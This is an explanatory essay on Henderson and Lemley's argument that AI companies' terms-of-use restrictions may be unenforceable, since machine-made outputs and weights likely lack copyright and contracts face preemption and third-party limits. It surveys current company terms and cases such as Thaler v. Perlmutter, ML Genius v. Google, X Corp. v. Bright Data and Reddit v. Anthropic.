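# Why AI terms-of-use restrictions may be legally unenforceable: the argument of Henderson and Lemley

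## The restrictions in AI terms of use and the case against them

AI terms of use are the conditions that an AI company attaches to its service, its models or the material those models produce. Anyone who opens a ChatGPT account or downloads a Llama model from Meta agrees to such terms. Many of them cover ordinary website matters such as billing and minimum age. The rest restrict how people use the technology, for instance by forbidding them to train a rival model with it or use it to impersonate someone. Companies and some lawmakers treat these restrictions as a working safeguard against misuse. It is doubtful that a US court would enforce them, because the companies probably own very little of what they give users.

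In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that these restrictions may be legally unenforceable. Peter Henderson is an assistant professor of computer science and public affairs at Princeton. Mark Lemley is a professor at Stanford Law School who also practices with the firm Lex Lumina. They posted a first version online in December 2024 (Henderson and Lemley 2024), and the Indiana Law Journal published the final one the next year. The final version keeps the same thesis but adds the dispute over DeepSeek, a Chinese company that critics accused of "IP theft" because its R1 model gave answers so similar to those of OpenAI's o1. The article covers copyright first, then contract, then other legal claims, and ends with advice to policymakers.

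### What the companies release

A generative AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as text, an image or code. The model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it does so. Training starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model better predicts its training data. Engineers choose the data and the method, but nobody writes the individual values. Inference software, a separate and fairly simple program, then runs the weights.

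Some companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models, run them on their own machines and alter them. Other companies offer closed models, keeping the weights on their servers and letting users send requests through a website or a programming interface (an API). This choice largely determines what a company can do when someone breaks its rules. The owner of a closed model can shut the offender's account, but a company that has published its weights can only watch for misuse and then go to court.

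Outputs are valuable in their own right because they can be used as training data. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. A developer sends a large and varied set of prompts to a strong model, records the answers, and trains a second model to reproduce them. In 2023, Stanford researchers further trained Meta's Llama on answers from ChatGPT to produce Alpaca, a model much smaller than ChatGPT with similar output. Companies also distill their own models. In August 2026, Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) introduced developers to Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta distilled from its larger Muse.

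### What the terms forbid

Competition restrictions forbid using a model or its outputs to build a competing model or product. Henderson and Lemley collected examples from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI's March 2023 terms barred using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Meta's July 2023 license for Llama 2 barred using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model". Midjourney, which makes an image generator, barred using its service to develop "competitive products or services" of any kind.

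Responsible-use restrictions forbid harmful uses. In early 2025, OpenAI's policy prohibited impersonating people without consent, and Anthropic's prohibited using its models to create political campaigns. OpenRAIL, a family of licenses for openly released models, prohibits using them for medical advice. Some of the prohibited conduct is already illegal, but some, like cheating on an essay, is mostly legal. Companies don't always back a rule with a technical block. Henderson and Lemley found that models would answer requests for medical, financial or legal advice that the terms prohibited.

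OpenAI and Anthropic have hardly changed their competition restrictions since. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since January 1, 2026, still ban using output for competing models. They also ban extracting output automatically and, more generally, "illegal, harmful, or abusive activity". OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* repeat the competition restriction. The services agreement OpenAI was using in June 2025 gave business customers slightly more freedom by allowing for a "Permitted Exception". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) still forbid developing competing products and training AI models, and now forbid reselling the service too. They also forbid using the service to deceive anyone or to access systems without authorization.

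Google has slightly expanded its restrictions. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) barred developing competing models and attempting to extract the weights, and by early 2025 Google had added a ban on reverse engineering any component of the service. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, a May 2026 summary by a service that tracks such documents, still lists developing competing models among the forbidden uses.

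In July 2024 Meta dropped its clause against improving other language models, according to the line-by-line comparison in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024). Meta replaced it with a rule that developers who build a new model on Llama must put "Llama" at the start of its name. The responsible-use restrictions stayed, and Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* makes the acceptable-use policy part of the contract. Meta's newest open model, Muse Glimmer, has neither kind of restriction. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) gives its license as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that doesn't limit the purposes for which people use the work. Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, called this "markedly different from Llama", as quoted by Saini (2026) in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*. If Henderson and Lemley are right, Meta could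 have enforced little of what it gave up. Llama itself remains under the older license, and a separate agreement, which ConductAtlas dates to July 2026, covers the models that Meta serves from its own computers.

The same terms that restrict how outputs may be used also give up the company's claim to own them. OpenAI assigns to the user all its "right, title, and interest, if any" in the output. Anthropic does the same, also with "if any", provided the user complies with its terms. Google promises not to claim ownership. As far as OpenAI is concerned, a ChatGPT user therefore owns an answer but still may not train a competing model on it.

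### Property and contract

Henderson and Lemley write that "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't," and their argument depends on this difference. A property right such as copyright binds everyone, including people who have never heard of the owner, while a contract binds only those who agreed to it.

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot fifty thousand questions and posts the answers on a public website. A second firm, which has never used the chatbot, downloads the answers and trains a model on them. If the chatbot's maker held copyright in the answers, it could sue the second firm for infringement, and the firm would need a defense such as fair use. If the maker has only a contract, its claim is against the customer, because the second firm never agreed to the terms. Even the customer may not have breached the contract, because AI companies generally don't prohibit users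 from sharing outputs.

A copyright license is permission from a copyright owner to do what would otherwise infringe the copyright. An open-source license, for example, lets anyone copy the code on certain conditions, and a person who copies it in breach of those conditions infringes because they have no permission. Where no copyright exists, people need no permission to copy, so the license is at most a promise by whoever accepted it.

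### The argument in five premises

Henderson and Lemley do not number their steps, but the case comes down to five.

1. **The companies hold no copyright in what users receive.** US copyright law requires a human author, and a machine produces both the outputs and the values of the weights. Weights also look like a functional object, a kind of procedure, which copyright does not cover.
2. **So they must rely on contract.** A company that wants to enforce its terms has to show that the person it is suing agreed to them.
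3. **Copyright law may override the contract.** Under the rule of preemption, federal law displaces state law in some cases, and contract law is state law. Some courts will not let a company use a contract to recreate control over copying that Congress chose not to grant.
4. **A valid contract still misses third parties.** People re-upload open-weight models with the license altered or missing, and they post outputs in public datasets. Whoever picks up the material there has made no agreement with the company.
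5. **Other statutes do not fill the gap.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, punishes access without permission, and a user who breaks the terms usually had permission. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects technical locks on copyrighted works, which leads back to the first premise.

The second step alone does a company little harm, because American courts readily enforce website contracts. Henderson and Lemley themselves call the requirements minimal and say that any AI company could meet them. The third step is the contested one. If a court rejects it, the fourth still stands, but the argument then shows only that the terms are unenforceable against people who never accepted them. For a company that releases open-weight models, that is nearly as bad as having no enforceable terms, because users can pass the files to others who never agreed to anything.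 A company with a closed model would keep much of its protection, since its users mostly hold accounts.

Preemption also threatens competition restrictions more than responsible-use restrictions. A ban on training a rival model with a model's outputs is close to a ban on copying them, which is a matter for copyright law, while a ban on impersonating a private person concerns privacy and deception. Henderson and Lemley therefore expect competition restrictions to fare worst, and they think some narrow responsible-use restrictions, the ones furthest from copying, could survive.

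Henderson and Lemley's conclusion is milder than their title. They write that they "don't want to overstate the case" and accept that some terms may well hold against a user who actually agreed to them. The chances depend partly on where the company sues. Federal appeals courts in different regions can disagree until the Supreme Court rules, and the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, has been especially reluctant to let copyright law displace a contract. Henderson and Lemley also limit their claim about model weights, saying that copyright is unlikely "in most cases". They predict long and uncertain litigation, which is a poor basis for a safeguard, but they do not conclude that the terms are void.

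### Why the question matters for policy

Companies have offered these terms to the government as a reason to trust open releases. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, requested comments on models with widely available weights. It asked, among other things, how open models affect fairness in areas such as health care, criminal justice and housing. Meta answered that it had published guides to responsible use and that its policy for Llama 2 "prohibits specific high risk use cases". Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion image models, first described technical measures such as filtering unsafe content out of the training data, then said that its most capable models came with licenses that prohibit "a range of unlawful or misleading applications".

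Terms-of-use restrictions matter more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because users can remove whatever safety training the company put in. If no court will enforce a restriction, the company is in effect only asking users to comply. NTIA nonetheless included among the options in its 2024 report a rule requiring a government agency to review and approve model licenses before a company released the weights.

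California's AI Transparency Act goes further by requiring a contract term. Under the Act, makers of certain generative systems must include a hidden marker that identifies the output as AI-made. A maker that licenses its system to another firm must require by contract that the firm preserve the system's ability to add the marker, and must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that the firm has removed that ability. Henderson and Lemley point out that revoking the license achieves little if the firm never needed a license to use the system.

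When Henderson and Lemley published in 2025, no court had tested these restrictions. To their knowledge, no model creator had sought damages or an injunction under its terms. Companies had acted in other ways. OpenAI banned a developer who used its model to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, then a presidential candidate. Meta sent copyright takedown notices against unofficial copies of Llama, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. There had been suitable cases for a lawsuit. People had regularly modified open image generators to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which the licenses typically forbid, but the model makers sued none of them. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites for making such images in August 2024.

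Henderson and Lemley suspect that the companies did not sue because they knew their legal position was weak. They dismiss cost as an explanation because these are some of the largest companies in the world. The inference is plausible but not strong, and they also offer another explanation. AI companies train on material scraped from other people's websites, often against those sites' terms, so a court victory for terms of use could later hurt them. For that reason alone, a company with a good contract claim might choose not to sue.

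## Whether AI companies hold copyright in what they release

A company that decided to sue would do best to claim copyright infringement, as software companies do when someone breaks a license. To do so, it must own a copyright in something the defendant copied. Henderson and Lemley consider the outputs, the weights, the training data and the code that runs the model. They think the company probably holds a copyright in the code, which users can easily replace, but probably has no useful copyright in the other three.

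### Conditions and promises in a license

A term in a copyright license can be a condition or a covenant. Breaking a condition is infringement, because the permission to use the work depended on it. A covenant is only a promise, so breaking it is a breach of contract.

In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit considered whether violating a software license was copyright infringement or only a breach of contract. Robert Jacobsen ran a group that gave away software for programming the chips in model trains. The license let anyone copy and change the files "provided that" they marked their changes and met other requirements. A competitor, Matthew Katzer, used parts of the files in a commercial product without the authors' names or the copyright notices. The trial court found at most a breach of contract and refused an injunction. The Federal Circuit set that decision aside because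 "provided that" normally signals a condition under California law, so Jacobsen could sue for infringement. Katzer never disputed that Jacobsen owned the copyright, whereas a lawsuit over Llama would probably begin with a dispute over whether Meta owns one.

A company without a copyright in its model has no permission to withdraw from users who break the license. This weakens open-weight licenses most, because the company has no account to close either. Meta's rule that models built on Llama must carry the Llama name depends on the threat of withdrawing permission, as do the lighter conditions of Apache 2.0, such as passing on a copy of the license. According to Meeker's *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues*, open-source developers have enforced their licenses through copyright for decades. She describes one attempt to enforce a license without copyright,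 in which the Software Freedom Conservancy sued Vizio only under contract law and asked the court to order the release of source code. That case was still awaiting trial when she wrote in 2024.

Even a company with a secure copyright might have to enforce many of its responsible-use restrictions through contract law rather than copyright law. Henderson and Lemley note that in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that breaking a license term infringes copyright only if the term is linked to the owner's rights under copyright. A requirement to include the license when redistributing the weights has such a link, but a ban on using the model for medical advice probably doesn't, since the company is objecting to the advice and not to any copying.

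### Outputs

In March 2023 the Copyright Office applied the human-authorship rule to generative AI. It compared prompts to "instructions to a commissioned artist" because the user describes what they want and the machine determines how to carry it out. If a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure, so the poem has no human author. Someone who edits or arranges such material can still hold copyright in their contribution. The Office registered a graphic novel, *Zarya of the Dawn*, as a compilation but refused to protect the individual images, which the image generator Midjourney had produced.

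On this reasoning, the AI company has an even weaker claim than the user, who at least asked for a poem. The company built a system that could write one, but nobody there had this poem in mind.

The rule has since survived a challenge. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture made by a system he called the Creativity Machine, naming the machine as the author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the refusal because a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The court based this requirement on the wording of the Copyright Act as a whole. Under the Act, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, the author's family can inherit certain rights, and a transfer needs a signature, none of which makes sense for a machine. In March 2026 the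 Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. As Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) points out, the justices can still take up the question in a later case.

*Thaler* also weakens the argument that an AI company owns the copyright in its model's output because the model is like an employee. An employer counts as the author of what its employees create at work, and Thaler argued that he owned the picture in the same way. The trial court answered that an employer can take over only a copyright that exists, and this picture never had one. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company's claim.

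The best objection is that an AI company could claim to be the author because it created the AI. The D.C. Circuit left this question open. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but the judges did not consider this because he had failed to raise it before the Copyright Office. They also wrote that the human-authorship rule does not prevent people from copyrighting works they make with AI. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary on the decision, expects the rule to have little practical effect, because courts can name as author "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence".

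An AI company would still have to show that it contributed something creative to the particular output, and the user is better placed to do that. Jason Allen, who made a prize-winning image with Midjourney, is trying to show that he made such a contribution in a Colorado federal court. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that he compares his use of the generator to the use of a camera. In January 2026 the government asked the court to uphold the refusal to register the image (U.S. Copyright Office, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The court had not ruled by June. Neither result would help Midjourney, because Allen will own the image if he wins and nobody will own it if he loses.

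The U.S. Copyright Office's general position leaves the status of many AI-generated works uncertain. The Office received more than 10,000 comments before publishing *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), whose second part covers copyright in AI-generated works. According to a lawyer quoted in the Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge*, the Office's principles are that a work with no human involvement gets no protection and a work with some human involvement might.

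The companies have also assigned whatever rights they might own in outputs to their users. Anthropic does so only for users who comply with its terms, so it could argue that it keeps the copyright in whatever other users generate, though this helps only if the output can be copyrighted at all. Midjourney's terms, as Henderson and Lemley recorded them, required companies with more than $1 million in yearly revenue to buy a "Pro" or "Mega" plan before they could own their images. If the images have no human author, buying the plan gave those companies no copyright in them.

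Copyright law therefore probably does not stop anyone from distilling a chatbot by training on its answers. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, reaches this conclusion about Anthropic's complaint that DeepSeek and other Chinese firms had extracted Claude's abilities through millions of queries. Karim adds that distillation copies a model's behavior and not its text, but this point is weaker, because a developer who saves millions of answers to train on has copied a great deal of text. That copying is lawful under copyright because the answers have no human author.

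### Model weights

The argument about weights has two parts, and it's worth keeping them apart because they are not equally strong.

The first reason to doubt that model weights are copyrightable is that no human wrote the individual numbers. Henderson and Lemley argue that if a prompt is like an instruction to an artist, so is a training run, and that engineers' influence on any single weight may be even more remote than a prompter's influence on an output. Researchers can precisely edit particular behaviors, but these edits affect only a small part of what a model does.

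An AI company would answer that a photographer doesn't place each grain of silver on the film, either. Photographs have copyright because the photographer arranged the scene, and engineers spend months arranging a training run. Allen makes the same camera argument about prompts, and a ruling in his favor might strengthen the argument about training. But a photographer has a picture in mind and can recognize it in the result, while engineers aim at a level of performance that many different sets of weights would reach. Having many ways to write an ordinary program suggests that the programmer made a creative choice, but the random starting values and the training algorithm determine which set of weights results.

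The second part is that weights are functional. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection. McCabe (2026), a former chief intellectual-property counsel at the outsourcing firm Genpact, relies mainly on this point in *Shadow Derivatives*. He describes weights as internal states of a system that nobody can read as expression. He traces the exclusion to *Baker v. Selden* (1879), in which the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping method did not cover the method. In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), a federal appeals court likewise refused to protect the menu commands of a spreadsheet program.

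Software is a counterexample, since every program is functional and programs do have copyright. A compiler turns a programmer's source code into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Hardly anyone can read object code, yet in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) a federal appeals court held that copying it infringes copyright. Downloading a model also copies the whole file exactly, whereas the defendants in the cases about functionality had mostly copied one element, such as an interface. The Copyright Act defines a computer program as "a set of statements or instructions" used in a computer to bring about a result, which could plausibly describe a file of weights.

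Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is protected because a person wrote the source code and the compiler only translated it, whereas weights are not a translation of anything a person wrote. This is a good reply, but it relies on authorship and does not strengthen the functional argument. If a court decided that engineers do author weights, section 102(b) alone might not defeat protection, because courts assessing ordinary programs remove the functional elements and protect what remains. McCabe would say that nothing remains in the case of weights, but no court seems to have applied this test to them.

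Recent rulings on AI training do not settle whether AI companies hold copyright in what they release. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup held that training language models on copyrighted books was fair use and "exceedingly transformative". McCabe reads this as confirmation that weights contain no protected expression, but fair use excuses copying that would otherwise infringe. Alsup was also deciding whether Anthropic had infringed the book authors' copyrights, not whether Anthropic owned what the training produced.

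Meta came closest to testing that question when it sent takedown notices, including one to the code-hosting site GitHub, over the first Llama model, whose weights leaked in March 2023. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner can ask a website to remove material without going to court first. If the person who posted it objects, the owner generally has to sue to keep it offline. Meta was willing to claim a copyright in the weights, but it gave up once recipients began to object, so no judge had to decide whether it owned one. Its retreat is weak evidence that it doubted the claim, since by then winning in court would not have undone the leak.

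### Training data

If the weights have no copyright of their own, a company might argue that they contain copyrighted material, most obviously the training data. But companies take most of that data from the internet and do not own it.

AI companies might still hold copyright in their selection of training data. US law has no separate right in databases, but it protects a collection if someone chose or arranged the contents with some creativity. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that an ordinary telephone directory did not meet this requirement. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a typical training set does. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and filter it automatically. Taking everything available is not a creative choice, and any copyright would cover only the deliberate filtering decisions.

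A 2025 ruling by a Delaware federal court makes it easier to claim copyright in a selection. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters attaches to court opinions, and the court held that this was not fair use. It also accepted that a headnote copied word for word from a public-domain opinion can have copyright because an editor chose the passage, a position that Penn Libraries criticizes. By that reasoning, a carefully assembled training set might qualify too. The court allowed an immediate appeal, so its reasoning may be overturned.

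Even if a company held copyright in its selection of training data, that would help it little against someone who downloads the model's weights. That person has not copied the dataset, so the company would have to show that the model is substantially similar to the selection. But training does not preserve a dataset as a collection, because some examples shape the model a great deal while others have almost no effect.

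A company could try to get around this by writing some text itself, training the model until it memorized the text, and then claiming that everyone who copies the weights also copies the text. Henderson and Lemley think no company would risk this, because authors and newspapers are suing AI companies on the theory that models contain their work. OpenAI has told a court that the copied passages the *New York Times* found in its model's answers were "highly anomalous". Arguing in another case that its models store text would undermine that defense.

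European courts have split over whether a model's weights contain the works used to train it. A Munich court held that song lyrics had become embedded in OpenAI's model and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover this, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. In Getty Images' suit against Stability AI, a UK court held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy because they store learned patterns and not the images, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Both cases concern the rights of the people whose work was used in training, rather than ownership of the weights. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about ownership under EU and Canadian law.

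### The code that runs the model

Inference software is the only part of the package in which a company probably holds copyright, since programmers have traditionally written it by hand. The company could make its terms a condition of using that code and sue anyone who ran the code while violating them.

Users can get around this by running the weights with different software. Developers deliberately make inference software interchangeable, and many free programs can load the same files. A company could try to prevent this by releasing weights that work only with its own program. Competitors would then study that program and write a compatible one, and Henderson and Lemley think the law would let them. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that it was fair use for Google to copy parts of the Java programming interface so that programmers could use familiar commands on a new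 platform.

Even this copyright is less secure if a coding model wrote the software. Under the Copyright Office's 2023 guidance, an applicant must disclose and disclaim AI-generated material, and can claim only the human-written parts and any creative arrangement of the whole. A company would then own the code its engineers wrote or substantially reworked, and perhaps the overall structure if they designed it. An engineer who typed a request and accepted the result would be in the same position as the user who asked for a poem. The reply about object code would also work against the company, because object code gets its copyright from human-written source code, and a human may have written very little of the source.

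## Whether users are bound by contract, and when copyright law overrides it

A company that has to rely on contract instead of copyright must first show that the defendant agreed to its terms.

### Who has agreed to the terms

Most American courts ask only whether a website gave reasonable notice of its terms, usually through a conspicuous link. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit sorted online agreements by how the user accepts them. "Clickwrap," which requires the user to click to agree, is enforceable. "Browsewrap," a set of terms posted somewhere on a site that supposedly binds every visitor, is not enforceable. A "sign-in wrap" is a notice near the login button that anyone who continues accepts the terms. The court placed it between these two, so a company that relies on one can't be sure of winning.

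Most of the large AI companies meet this standard. When Henderson and Lemley checked, ChatGPT used a sign-in wrap, Anthropic required people to accept its terms before opening a Claude account, and Meta and Stability AI used clickwrap for their official downloads. But other websites offered Stability AI's image models with no terms on the page.

Even a valid contract may not cover what the defendant did. In January 2024, Meta lost a contract claim against Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data, because Bright Data had scraped public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in. Guy Rub, in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, suggests a platform could avoid this result by drafting its terms more tightly, perhaps adding browsewrap for visitors without accounts. *Chabolla*, decided in 2025, makes the browsewrap suggestion doubtful.

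### People who never agreed

In the earlier example, a customer posts fifty thousand chatbot answers online and a stranger trains a rival model on them. Courts have occasionally bound strangers to terms that stay attached to a particular object or program and appear to each new user, but a chatbot's answer has no terms attached.

OpenAI has a claim against the customer only if a term was broken. Henderson and Lemley think that reading OpenAI's clause against assigning rights as a ban on passing outputs along is inconsistent with how the company behaves. OpenAI has a better claim if the customer knowingly helped a competitor break the terms, though even a person who runs queries on a competitor's behalf may not have broken any.

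If the company proves a breach, it still has to prove damages. The customer may well have paid for every query. The company's real loss is the business it later loses to the rival model. To measure that loss, it would have to work out how much of the rival's success came from these particular answers. The customer may also be an individual or small business that could never pay the damages. A court order against the customer would not apply to the stranger's model either.

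### Agreement as an extra element

A competitor that opens its own account and trains on the answers it receives has accepted the terms and broken them, so its best defense is preemption, the argument that federal copyright law overrides the contract.

Section 301 of the Copyright Act, the basis for express preemption, displaces a state-law claim if the material comes within the subject matter of copyright and the state-law right is equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to reproduce a work. Most courts test for equivalence by asking whether the claim requires an extra element, beyond copying, that makes it different in nature from copyright infringement. Requiring proof that the defendant copied on purpose, for example, is not enough.

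Courts disagree about whether the agreement itself is an extra element. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a license that came with a packaged database forbade commercial use. Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit enforced the license even though the buyer had no chance to negotiate, reasoning that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. On this view, copyright law almost never preempts a contract claim, since every contract involves an agreement.

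The Second Circuit took the opposite view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of copying its transcriptions through an intermediary and showing them in search results, which drew visitors away from its site. Because Genius did not own the lyrics, it sued for breach of its terms of service. Google argued that it had paid the lyrics' owners. Genius lost because the judges held that it was using contract law to control reproduction, which copyright law already governs.

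Henderson and Lemley call this "almost exactly the same scenario as knowledge distillation". A chatbot's maker also wants to control the copying of text it doesn't own. Unlike the lyrics, which songwriters wrote, a chatbot's answer may have no author.

Henderson and Lemley count the Second, Sixth and "perhaps" Ninth Circuits as rejecting *ProCD*, but Rub, a law professor at Ohio State, reads the Ninth Circuit's cases as leaning toward it. The disagreement matters because the Ninth Circuit covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based.

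### Judge Alsup's three reasons

Conflict preemption bars the enforcement of state law when it would obstruct what Congress was trying to do. Easterbrook didn't rule on it in *ProCD*, although the parties had briefed it, so courts that follow *ProCD* could still apply it.

Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz v. Anthropic*, relied on it in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had scraped public data from X, the social network formerly called Twitter, and sold it. X sued for breach of its terms, among other claims. Alsup held that copyright law preempted the claims about scraping and selling data, for three reasons:

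- **Ownership.** Users keep the copyright in their posts and give X only a non-exclusive license. X had no right to stop others from copying the posts, but its terms would have given it that power.
- **Fair use.** X's terms banned scraping even where the copying would have been fair use.
- **The public domain.** X was also trying to control material that copyright leaves free for everyone, such as user names and likes.

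Alsup distinguished X's terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies. X imposes the same terms on hundreds of millions of people, so the terms work more like legislation. He also wrote that copyright law should not displace state privacy laws, but that exception did not help X because it was selling access to the same data.

Rub welcomes the decision because companies cannot avoid it by rewording their contracts. He also expects resistance. Alsup comes close to treating fair use as a right, when it is traditionally only a defense to infringement. In an earlier scraping dispute that judges often cite in favor of open access to public data, LinkedIn eventually beat the scraper, hiQ, by enforcing its user agreement.

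X later alleged that scrapers had overloaded its servers, causing intermittent failures, according to MediaPost's *X Corp. Can Revive Scraping Battle With Bright Data, Judge Rules*. In November 2024 Alsup let X revive its claims about access to its servers but again held that copyright law preempted its claims about scraped data, according to MLex's *California federal judge limits X Corp. data-scraping case to claims over access* (2024). His reasoning does not bind other judges.

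### Bans on competing models

A court would probably refuse to enforce a ban on training a rival model with a chatbot's answers if it followed *Genius*, but would probably enforce the ban if it followed *ProCD*. Henderson and Lemley hope that such a case might persuade judges to limit *ProCD* to traditional signed contracts.

Henderson and Lemley also think all of Alsup's objections apply to these bans. The company would control text that Congress left unowned and restrict users who have been told the text is theirs. It would also deny competitors the fair use argument that AI companies make when they train on other people's work.

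The comparison with X's case is weaker than this suggests. If nobody owns a chatbot's answer, a competitor can copy it without relying on fair use, so the terms don't override that defense. X's users also held copyrights that X's terms could interfere with, while most chatbot users have none in the answers. Alsup's concern about the public domain does apply to chatbots, and it is probably the strongest argument against these bans.

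A court could also refuse to enforce a competition restriction on antitrust or public-policy grounds. Companies are generally free to choose whom they deal with, and hiQ lost its argument that antitrust law required LinkedIn to give it access to data. But courts are more suspicious of a company that will deal only with people who promise not to compete. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a judge refused to dismiss a complaint that LinkedIn gave firms that had made such a promise better access to its programming interfaces. In April 2025 Alsup let Bright Data proceed with most of its counterclaims that X's terms created an illegal monopoly on public data (Bloomberg Law, *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper*, 2025). Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges ask only whether the allegations are plausible.

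### Noncommercial and responsible-use terms

Some developers release model weights for research but forbid commercial use. Such a ban resembles a requirement that commercial users pay, and courts usually enforce promises to pay. *ProCD* upheld a ban on commercial use. The Second Circuit might refuse to enforce one, though, if the "use" were just copying uncopyrightable material. Alsup's approach also weighs against enforcement, because he counted X's wish to be paid against X. Henderson and Lemley add that a company that wants money could charge for the model, whereas a noncommercial license excludes competitors no matter how much they would pay.

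Responsible-use restrictions are more likely to be enforceable. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group in the United States running a disinformation campaign through a version of ChatGPT that requires no login. The group hides its location, pastes social media posts into ChatGPT, and posts ChatGPT's replies as if a person had written them. After national news outlets blame OpenAI, the company sues the group's leaders for breach of contract.

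The leaders would argue preemption, because everything the group did involved copying and displaying text that OpenAI does not own. OpenAI would answer that it objects to the deception and the damage to its reputation. It would find some support in *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), a Ninth Circuit case about the right of publicity, which protects people's names and likenesses. The clothing company published a photograph of surfers, named them, and sold copies of the shirts they wore in it. The surfers' claim survived because the company had gone well beyond republishing a photograph. A court could likewise treat the deceptive purpose of the ChatGPT posts as an extra element.

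OpenAI might lose this case before the court reached the question of preemption. If the group never logged in, OpenAI would have to show that the group's members had enough notice of the terms to accept them, and the leaders may never have opened the site themselves.

Some rules that look like responsible-use restrictions are about copying. Midjourney once threatened in its terms to collect money from users who knowingly infringed someone else's intellectual property and cost the company money by doing so. Henderson and Lemley think such a contract claim would be close to the one in *Genius*. They would exempt bans on deceiving people or interfering with elections from conflict preemption, much as Alsup exempted privacy laws, unless a company was using the ban to disguise a commercial restriction. But they concede that even these bans could face serious challenges if other courts adopt Alsup's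 analysis.

### Text without an author

The weakest premise in the argument for express preemption is that section 301 applies to machine-made text. Section 301 covers only material within the subject matter of copyright, which consists of original works of authorship. If a chatbot's answer has no human author, it may not be a work of authorship, and section 301 would then not preempt the company's contract. This objection is awkward for Henderson and Lemley because it relies on their own claim that nobody wrote the outputs.

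Henderson and Lemley reply that copyright law can preempt state-law claims even over material it does not protect. In *Wrench v. Taco Bell* (2001), the Sixth Circuit wrote that the "shadow" of the Copyright Act's preemption is broader than "the wing of its protection". Courts have therefore rejected state-law claims over facts and unoriginal collections, including an uncopyrightable database in *Lipscher v. LRP Publications* (2001). Copyright law leaves such material unprotected so that the public can use it, and a contract restricting that use would defeat the purpose.

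The Eleventh Circuit, which had decided *Lipscher*, ruled the other way in *Dunlap v. G&L Holding Group* (2004). It held that section 301 did not preempt the plaintiff's claim that the defendant had taken his ideas, because ideas fall entirely outside the subject matter of copyright. Henderson and Lemley consider the decision plainly wrong and hope that other courts will ignore it.

*Dunlap* is a bigger problem for Henderson and Lemley's argument about weights than for the one about outputs. The Copyright Act excludes ideas and procedures in the same subsection, and they argue that weights are a kind of procedure. A judge who followed *Dunlap* could accept that Meta has no copyright in Llama's weights and, for that reason, enforce Meta's license against someone who had agreed to it.

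None of these cases involved a work without an author. People compiled the database in *Lipscher*, even if without originality. Henderson and Lemley's better argument may be that a poem is a literary work whoever or whatever produced it, and that whether section 301 applies should depend on the kind of material. A court could also avoid the question by using conflict preemption, which does not require the material to fit a category. It would then have to decide that Congress wanted machine-made text to be free for everyone to use, although Congress wrote the current Act in 1976 and may have had no view on this.

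### Reddit v. Anthropic

The best recent evidence against the preemption argument comes from a case against an AI company. In June 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court for copying its users' posts with bots and training Claude on them. Reddit claimed breach of contract and made four other claims under state law. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright.

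In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to state court. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), she agreed that Reddit's content was within the subject matter of copyright but found that every claim had an extra element beyond those of copyright infringement. For the contract claim, she pointed to the user agreement's limits on how people access the site and its ban on conduct that harms Reddit's systems.

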